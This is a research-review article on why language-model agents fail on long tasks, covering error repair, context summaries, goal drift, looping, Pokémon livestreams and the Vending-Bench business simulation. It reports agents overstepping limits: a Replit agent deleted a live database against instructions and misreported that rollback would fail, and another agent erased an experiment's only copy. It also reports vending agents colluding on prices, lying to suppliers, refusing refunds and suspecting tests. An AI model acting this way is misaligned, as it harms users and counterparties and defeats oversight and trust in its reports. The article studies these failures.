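The study sampled only failed runs, which limits what can be concluded from its finding that no response removed the error. A team that had fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded, so its run would not have been in the sample. The study is therefore better evidence of how repair fails than of how often it fails. Its other weaknesses are that a language model did all the annotation and that 26 of the 58 runs in one collection ended because a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, a fault outside the agents themselves.

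Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. Restarting an agent from a saved point is therefore a weak remedy unless the agent is also told what went wrong.

### Errors that a retry cannot undo

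In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor building an app with Replit's coding agent, reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. An agent can correct a faulty file by editing it and running the tests again, but it could not correct this mistake by trying again, because the data were gone.

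The agent then made a second error by telling Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data. The repair depended on a backup outside the agent and on a person who didn't believe the agent's report. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones, which would make the same error less damaging whatever the model does.

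Rahman and colleagues describe a similar case from 2026. An agent building a software project in a test environment ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then completed the project, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

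Even undramatic mistakes can do lasting damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would have ended the wait but would not have restored the account's name.

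### Cleaning up the record without repairing the damage

Scaffolds affect repair through what they keep in the agent's history. Removing past errors helped ordinary models on the adding task, which took place entirely in text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing errors that had also changed something outside the text.

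Researchers stopped agents at 319 points, each just after an agent had stored a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. In some runs, they received the original history with a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value. In others, they received a history rewritten to look as if the agent had stored the correct value. The plan still contained the error in every case.

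The new agent got 66% of the remaining entries right with the truthful note, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. It got 44% right with the rewritten history, compared with 50% with the original. Both versions of the history contained the correct value, so seeing it was not enough for the agent to get the entry right. This may be because agents use the history as a list of what remains to be done, and the rewritten version made the faulty entry look finished.

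In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the message an agent received after writing to a database. When the write had not taken effect, task success was 28% after a false success message and 45% after a truthful error message. When the write had taken effect, the success message raised task success from 38% to 49%.

The researchers created these mismatches on purpose, but mismatches also occur on their own. In the 1,350 ordinary runs that supplied the starting points, agents declared the task done 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, a wrong value remained that the tool had confirmed storing.

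Deleting a failed attempt can also make an agent repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Removing the failed call from the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it left the model with the same text that had produced the call. For a shop agent, a summary that reads "drinks reordered" after a failed order is worse than one that records that the order failed and nobody has placed another.

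### Fewer errors and more repairs in newer models

In an early comparison between model generations, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined 31 failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs of a later model. It reports that newer models adapted to their mistakes far more often, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. The newer models still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information themselves. Because all of these runs failed, they show how the models went wrong but not how often they recovered.

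*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides better numbers, from agents working with browsers, documents and spreadsheets through a screen. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired if the agent later removed the problem or found a valid way around it, even if it didn't finish the whole task. Two Claude models, released about seven months apart in 2025, worked on the same set of tasks.

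| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 304 | 339 |
| Errors per run | 1.93 | 1.01 |
| Share of errors repaired | 46% | 66% |
| Unrepaired errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Unrepaired errors per run fell by a factor of three from the older model to the newer one. The number of errors fell by a factor of 1.9 and the share left unrepaired by a factor of 1.6, so fewer errors explain slightly more than half of the improvement and better repair the rest. Both explanations for failure on long tasks were partly right here. The comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of training, and the researchers discarded more of the older model's runs as incomplete.

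Agents repaired 725 errors across all the models, 172 of them without any visible sign of having noticed the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that recovery depends little on noticing the error.

GPT-5 repaired 33% of its errors in a separate set of web tasks. This figure can't be compared with the Claude models' results because the tasks and scaffold were different, and the records had no original screenshots, which made repairs harder to confirm.

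### Training for recovery

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing the task and teaches repair only indirectly. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) trains for repair directly. The starting model, the small Qwen3-8B, made at least one error in 84% of its runs on two sets of tool-use tasks and later repaired only 18.7% of its wrong steps.

The method first has the agent attempt each task several times. A program looks for points where attempts that began identically led to better or worse results, and for places where an attempt looped. A stronger model then writes a hint about what to reconsider. The program restores the simulated environment to its state after the doubtful action, and the agent continues with the hint. Training rewards the new actions according to how much they improved the result. The training text omits the hint, so the agent has to learn to reconsider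 without one.

The agent therefore practises after its mistake has already had consequences, which is closer to a shopkeeper's problem than starting afresh. Li and Cai report better average results than existing training methods on both benchmarks. But the method needs an environment that a program can restore exactly, which is impossible once real customers have received a wrong order.

A repair is more useful if the agent doesn't make the same mistake again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested a method called Self-Direction, in which an agent repairs a mistake and keeps a lesson from it. Agents worked on 185 tasks that they had previously got wrong, encountering each task three times. With Self-Direction, 67% of the repairs made at the first encounter still held at the third, compared with 43% for an agent that simply retried.

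Those percentages imply that Self-Direction repaired about 52 of the 185 mistakes on the first encounter, while simple retrying repaired about 42. Self-Direction helped much more with making repairs last than with producing them. After two full attempts, 133 of the mistakes remained.

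## Forgetting, losing the goal and repeating actions

If an agent running a shop orders the same drinks twice, the model may have overlooked the first order, or the scaffold may have removed the record of it from the model's context. Either could also explain why an agent drifts from its goal or repeats other actions. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the scaffold around one model or by running several models in one scaffold, and several groups did so in 2026.

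### Overlooked details in long texts

A 2025 study of context rot, cited in *Slipstream* (2026), found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the text got longer, even when it still contained everything the model needed.

Newer models still do worse on longer texts, but by very different amounts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding one passage among similar ones, answering questions, understanding code and recalling long conversations. Each model got one overall score for texts up to 128,000 tokens and another for texts up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average. It was 8.5% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% lower for GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned off.

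These figures understate the decline on the longest texts, because the wider range includes the shorter texts too. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, which implies an average of about 42 between 128,000 and a million tokens. But some of the decline is due to limited context windows. The test cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model, and GLM-4.7's window holds only about 200,000 tokens.

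Performance also falls at more ordinary lengths. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents.

Conflicting information may matter more than length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models on texts of the same length with different contents. A single statement that gave a different value for the item in question made the loss 9 to 110 times larger. A model's attention to the right passage explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while text length explained only 2 to 8%. These models had at most 3 billion parameters and the texts at most 32,000 tokens, so these proportions could differ in large models. If they don't,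 an agent's own history is an especially difficult text because it can contain several values for the same item, such as six different prices for ginger ale in a shop's record for one month.

The history also fills up with failed attempts, and agents then tend to give up. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models on web research. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or offered a wrong answer it was unsure of in 58% of runs, and Qwen3.5 did so in 53%. This usually happened long before their context windows were full.

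Xia and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 gave up more often in runs with more failed attempts, even when the runs were of similar length. It also gave up more often in longer runs, even when the share of failed attempts was similar. Hard questions cause both long runs and failed attempts, which could explain part of this pattern. However, the agents also gave up on questions that they answered correctly in most of their other runs.

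### Rules and facts that summaries drop

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran different models in the same scaffold, OpenCode, to find out what summaries lose. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

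On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. The models dropped rules despite explicit instructions in the scaffold to preserve constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that difference may come from how often each model had to summarise, since later summaries leave out more rules. The missing rules do not explain the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first summary.

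Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which people gave Claude Code 269 instructions in total. The next summary of the session kept 81% of the instructions. It lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files. Similarly, an agent running a shop can find past purchases in its order book, but not the owner's instruction never to use a certain supplier.

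This loss barely shows in benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when the scaffold summarised at 160,000 tokens as when it waited until 380,000, because their work was saved on disk. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the timing. On PaperBench, where agents reimplement published research, it scored 0.38 with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 when they came at 260,000 tokens or later. The experiment covered only a few tasks, with two runs of each, and cannot show whether GPT-5.4 coped better because it wrote better summaries or because it had more training in working from them.

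A summary can also cause an agent to lose its place. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* using AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps in which an agent can look up anything it has forgotten. They stopped runs by the model MiniMax-M3 at 590 points where the scaffold was about to summarise the recent history. The model then continued several times from each point, either with that history intact or with a summary instead. With the summary, its first action failed about 11 more times per 100 continuations. It also repeated more of its earlier actions, especially from the second action onwards.

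Agents with summaries also often failed to end the task when they had finished it. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the model ended the task at the last decision of a run 45% of the time when it had a summary, 67% when it had the full history, and 77% when it had only the most recent text. The raw sequence of actions and results seems to show the agent's current position more clearly than a summary of what has been done.

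The limits in this experiment were very tight, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, which may be why summaries hurt MiniMax-M3 more than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. An agent with a full window often has no better option than summarising. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), in which a developer tests its own product, reports that summarising raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on long programming sessions by 12.3 percentage points. The improvement was barely statistically significant and disappeared when time was short.

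### Drifting away from the goal

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals required buying different stocks. The agent then received news articles and emails in favour of the other goal, but with no instruction to switch goals.

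The drift score measured how much less of its budget the agent invested according to its goal than in runs without this pressure. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, but drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the sole goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put all its new investments in the right stocks even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although it kept some of its old stocks in the hardest conditions. The other models also failed more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

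To test whether the agents drifted because the instructions were too far back, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, the models behaved worse as they saw more of these replies. Agents therefore seem to drift because they copy their past behaviour, much as the models in the addition test by Sinha and colleagues made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. But most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

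In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-4o mini drifted again under 30 quarters of pressure, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift in the same simulation.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued its mistakes, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the right goal. Teams of agents face this risk whenever a strong model continues the work of a weaker one. The risk also depends on the task. Most of the same models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order.

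Changing goals remained difficult even without an inherited record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it should switch but then didn't fully follow the new goal, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done very well on a similar test a year earlier. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the 2026 test reversed the order of the two goals, scored drift differently and used different instructions. It does show that a newer model won't necessarily follow its goals more consistently.

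In programming, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke their instructions more often when comments in the code appealed to a value such as security or privacy. As in the fund simulation, what the agents read mattered more than how long they had been working, since the number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

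### How loops start and what stops them

*DeLoop* (2026) counts an action as looping if an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. In one example, an agent searches three times for an unvisited server but never marks the one it found as visited, so every search returns that server. The definition is easy to check automatically, but it misses loops in which the results differ slightly. For example, an agent that checks an empty inbox every hour may see a new time on each check.

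An agent can repeat an action because its record contains many copies of that action or none. Many copies form a pattern that the model continues, as the agents' copying of random replies suggests. If a summary leaves out a completed action, the agent may do it again, just as the small models in *Feedback That Backfires* repeated calls that had been deleted from their record. Scaffolds therefore can't stop loops just by keeping the whole record or by deleting the failures.

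The scaffold determines how long a loop can last. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces endless loops to missing limits on turns, retries, time or spending. Common agent frameworks already offer such limits, but they stop the agent without helping it finish the task.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes an agent in which a fast, cheap model chooses most actions. When a detector finds repetition, a language model takes over and picks a different action. This improved results on long tasks and cost less than using the language model for every step. However, the detector only triggers after some repetition, which is too late if the repeated action was a payment.

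### Claude's long struggle with Pokémon Red

Since early 2025, successive Claude models have played the video game Pokémon Red on a public livestream, ClaudePlaysPokemon. The game takes tens of thousands of actions, many of which depend on something found much earlier, so it exposes all three failures. In one of the first runs, the model spent dozens of hours trying to leave one town. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* reports that the model finally got through the house that led to the exit, then jumped off a ledge back into town.

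Claude Opus 4.5 got much further, but by early 2026 it had taken 230,000 steps without finishing. About 70% of those steps were in two buildings. It searched an office tower for weeks for a key card that was lying on the ground, because it treated such items as worthless and lost track of which floors it had checked. In a mansion, it recorded wrong conclusions about which switches opened which doors and then relied on them. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow Up* reports that the model got out of loops better than its predecessors but was very dependent on its notes.

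Good notes also saved Opus 4.5 a great deal of time. When it needed an item it had walked past much earlier, it used its notes to find its way back quickly.

Opus 4.6 reached the last big obstacle, a cave with boulder puzzles, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It had trouble recognising the floor switches that the boulders had to cover. It once wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but deleted the note while tidying its files. The scaffold had preserved the note until then, so better storage would not have helped.

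Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* attributes this mainly to better vision. The developer had added a tool for enlarging parts of the screen, but the model could see the switches without it. Other changes make the runs harder to compare. Opus 4.7 could save screenshots and send more button presses in one step, which lowered its step count. It also happened to lack a move that earlier models had used to leave caves, losing their progress. But the developer had removed a second Claude that watched the player and warned it when it was stuck.

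Nobody ran the older models in the new scaffold, which would have separated these effects. Viewers thought Opus 4.7 was quicker to give up a failing approach. But it also sometimes left a puzzle it could have solved and went to another part of the game.

A scaffold that gave more help than Claude's let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finish Pokémon Blue in May 2025, about a year before Claude finished its game. Later Gemini runs succeeded with less help, including one in early 2026 with a scaffold comparable to Claude's. Newer Claude models also needed less help, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 could finish Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with no map or navigation aids.

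### Remedies compared on the same models

Xia and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of remedies for overfull contexts. They gave the same models the same questions and changed only how the scaffold managed the text. These are their results on BrowseComp, in percent of runs:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.5: correct | Qwen3.5: gave up or unsure and wrong | Qwen3.5: hit a limit | GLM-4.7: correct | GLM-4.7: gave up or unsure and wrong | GLM-4.7: hit a limit |
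|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35 | 53 | 0 | 34 | 58 | 0 |
| Summarise when the text gets long | 47 | 2 | 38 | 49 | 1 | 42 |
| Keep only the latest tool results | 44 | 34 | 4 | 42 | 39 | 6 |
| Hand parts of the search to fresh sub-agents | 54 | 6 | 30 | 44 | 4 | 43 |

Every remedy improved accuracy, and the best one depended on the model. Sub-agents, which start with an empty context and return only their conclusions, worked best for Qwen3.5, while GLM-4.7 did better with summaries. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model must be a strong agent to delegate well.

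Much of the benefit of summaries and sub-agents comes from searching for longer. With either one, the models made more than twice as many tool calls, and many runs in which they would have given up reached the 100-turn limit instead. Running the ordinary agent several times and discarding the attempts that ended in doubt worked about as well with the same number of tool calls on some question sets. Telling the agent to continue had almost no effect, lowering GLM-4.7's rate of giving up from 58.2% to 57.8%.

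Reminders work better when they are about the goal. Explicitly stating the agent's only goal greatly reduced drift in the fund simulation, and a clearer instruction to reinvest existing holdings made GPT-5-mini recover reliably from an inherited record.

External storage helps only if the model uses it well. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary, no model improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In Anthropic's tests with the card game Slay the Spire, however, a file for notes improved Claude Fable 5's results three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Newer models may therefore benefit more from the same scaffold, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

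The wording of the request for a summary also affects how well the agent performs. Min and colleagues automatically rewrote this request, favouring summaries that were followed by fewer failed or repeated actions. The new wording beat the other summarising methods on AppWorld. It also worked for a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which did slightly better overall with these summaries than with its full history.

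### Which failures have declined

Goal drift has declined most clearly. In the same simulation and under the same pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, while every newer model kept to a fixed goal. Most of the newer models still had trouble with a changed goal or another agent's bad record.

Forgetting has declined less. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.4's summaries left out an average of 1.76 of the three rules, compared with 2.73 for the slightly older GPT-5.3-Codex. When *ATLAS* extended its range of text lengths to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth, while the newer GPT-5.5 stayed third. A larger context window could account for some of that difference.

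The evidence on looping is the weakest. The Pokémon runs and METR's early comparison with GPT-4 both suggest that newer models leave loops sooner, but the Pokémon scaffold changed between runs and METR's sample was small. A fair test would run several generations of models in one scaffold and count repeated actions by a definition like *DeLoop*'s, with repeated waiting included.

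## Running a simulated vending business for a year

Vending-Bench measures how much money a model makes running a simulated vending machine. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents by having them run businesses, gives each new model the same machine. The agent emails suppliers, orders drinks and snacks, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. None of these tasks is hard on its own, but the agent has to keep doing them sensibly for thousands of steps.

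### The first version

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it a daily fee of $2. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent used a search engine to find real wholesalers and emailed them, and GPT-4o wrote the replies. A sub-agent, standing in for a person on site, stocked the machine, collected cash and changed prices. Each action moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning.

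The simulation used an equation to calculate what customers bought. GPT-4o gave each product a reference price, a normal sales volume and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a drink priced 10% above its reference price sells about 20% less. The program then adjusted sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer, and added random noise.

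The model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store unlimited notes. Its score was its net worth at the end: cash, money still in the machine, and unsold goods at wholesale price. Each model had five runs.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
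| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | still selling on day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

The human baseline is one person who had never seen the task and got through 67 simulated days in five hours, making about $5 a day. o3-mini made slightly more in total, but its runs were longer and it earned less per day. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did better than the person, and only on average.

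Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days. Every model went bankrupt at least once. The person thought a human would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however often they tried, which is plausible, though one run isn't enough to establish it.

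### An order that hadn't arrived yet

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived. It told the sub-agent to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date given in the supplier's confirmation, but the goods sometimes arrived later that day. The sub-agent then reported an error, which the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours and checking again.

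In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent treated the missing stock as a system failure. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that it was closing the business, and then found that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account. It wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that law enforcement should now handle the matter. By its count, the fees it considered stolen totaled $24, or twelve days' worth.

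Other models failed differently after the same misunderstanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had kept its $272.50. It emailed the supplier every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, down to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini wrote the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

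The first mistake did almost no damage in any of these runs. Nearly all the damage came from the agent not rechecking its belief, which supports the view that success on long tasks depends heavily on correcting mistakes. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and wrote hundreds of messages lamenting its existence, then noticed the date on an old email, realised that the goods had arrived, and started selling again.

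Some agents failed without any crisis, doing less each day as the months passed until sales stopped. Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, which should have made the job easier, but sales did not rise. The model seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day.

### Was a full context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the breakdowns did not come from memory limits. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the 30,000-token history filled up was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history was full. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token history than with a shorter one.

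The correlation between the day a model stopped selling and the day its history filled is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its history filled on day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its row describes a single run. The correlation for the other eight models is 0.81, but even that would not prove that full histories caused the failures, since a model's general pace of work affects both dates.

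The comparison also tests only one kind of memory problem. It is a reasonable check on whether agents fail because their input keeps growing, since the input stops growing once the history is full. But the scaffold then starts dropping old text, so an agent that fails weeks later may well have lost something it needed. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their histories had filled. Notes could have preserved the dropped information, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read any of them.

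The transcripts support Backlund and Petersson's conclusion better than the correlation does. In the delivery failures, the agent had the confirmation but misinterpreted it.

### A harder year

Andon Labs replaced the simulation in late 2025. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but now has to run the machine for a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. This takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a scaffold that has better tools for notes and reminders and trims the history at 69,000 tokens.

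The suppliers are harder to deal with than before. Some quote absurd prices or advertise one thing and sell another, and even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. Andon Labs based these complications on its experience with real vending machines.

The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, excluding unsold stock. This fixed a flaw in the old rules, which counted surplus stock towards the agent's net worth. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most successful run under those rules, the agent kept ordering new goods when it already had plenty in storage. Because the scoring changed, scores from the two versions can't be compared.

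### The best balance has tripled in a year

Gemini 3 Pro led at the launch with $5,478, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70. The latest leader is Gemini 4 Carbon with $16,484.21, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 15, 2026). Its lead over Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's score, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

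Comparing successive models from the same company shows how much of this came with new generations. The newer scores are from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each row runs from the oldest model to the newest.

| Family | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
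| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |

Grok went from near bankruptcy to a five-figure balance in four releases, and GPT-6 Sol made about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the job was the same each time, this is good evidence that newer models are getting better at long tasks. Claude is the exception. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, although Opus 5's margin of error is large enough that this may not be a real decline. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November, with $9,628.48.

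Andon Labs fits the record scores with a straight line that rises by $822 a month, whereas METR's time horizons grow exponentially. Because a single vending machine has limited sales, and a model that bargains twice as well does not earn twice as much, this difference does not show that agents improve more slowly at business than at programming.

When Andon Labs launched the second version, it calculated that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about a quarter of that. If the straight-line trend continues, models will need almost five more years to reach $63,000. That figure is an estimate by people who know how the simulation works, and no one has published a human score for the second version, so it's unclear how a competent newcomer would do.

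### What the better agents do

Andon Labs finds that agents in the best runs use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and buy goods cheaply by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

The second trait already mattered at the launch. Sherwood News reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept negotiating or looking for other suppliers until it got a reasonable offer, while OpenAI's model was too trusting. A year later, Fable 5.2 had a similar problem for a different reason. 新智元, drawing on a post by Andon Labs, reports that it placed only orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods.

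Fable 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested. It recalled details from the original Vending-Bench paper, such as each product's elasticity and reference price, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as tests. Its suspicions were often right, since the simulation does include dishonest and failing suppliers. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of its poor result. The model also had trouble keeping track of things.

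A low score may therefore no longer indicate unreliability, as it did in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over long tasks, which it was for the first models, because they collapsed or stopped working. An agent can now work steadily all year and still finish well behind because it pays too much for products such as ginger ale. Andon Labs attributed much of the gap between agents' results and its $63,000 estimate to a lack of analytical skill.

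The score is also fairly forgiving of errors. One uncorrected mistake can ruin a day's work in a pass-or-fail programming task, but in the vending business, as in many real businesses, a bad order costs perhaps $50 and the agent carries on. An agent can therefore finish a year with a good balance despite making many mistakes, so these results provide little evidence about whether agents can meet the standard of 99.9% or more that Rabanser and colleagues have in mind.

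### Lies, cartels and refused refunds

Andon Labs tells each agent that only its final bank balance counts. Some agents have taken this very literally.

Agents have fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, and each keeps its own profit. In a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games.

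Agents also lie to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

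GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. It also used its notes effectively but dishonestly, writing down a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Misconduct does not simply increase with each generation. Unlike Opus 5, Opus 5.5 never colluded, and it considered and rejected doing so about thirty times, although it continued to lie and to refuse refunds. Misconduct is also not necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any of the models that did. Lying clearly saved money in some deals, but a handful of models is too few to tell how much it adds to a year's balance.

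A higher balance is therefore not the same as better management. A shopkeeper who refuses fair refunds may have more cash at the end of the year but fewer customers the next, and the simulation covers only one year. Andon Labs lists influences on sales such as price, season and weather, but not how the agent has treated people. An owner would also have to pay usage fees of $810 for a year with Astra or $104 for a year with GPT-6 Sol, which reduces Astra's lead from about $1,090 to $380.

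*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer test with vending machines at several sites, argues more generally that final outcomes show little about why agents succeed or fail. It cites other business simulations that trace gains and losses to particular actions or score an agent separately on different parts of the job. Publishing refund and honesty rates next to each balance would be a simple start.

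### What has nearly disappeared, and what the simulation leaves out

The most dramatic failures of 2025 have nearly disappeared among the best models, which no longer stop selling halfway through the year, wait in endless loops or abandon the business over a late delivery. Their results are also much more consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run in the first version was worth about a fifth of its average. Andon Labs gives a margin of 7% for Astra's balance, and even if this is a standard error, individual runs would typically be within about 15% of the average. Weaker models can still do badly, as Grok 4.3's $35 result shows.

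Agents make fewer bad deals than they used to, but they still make some. Their false reports are more worrying, because some agents that believed false things about deliveries have been replaced by agents that knowingly deceive suppliers.

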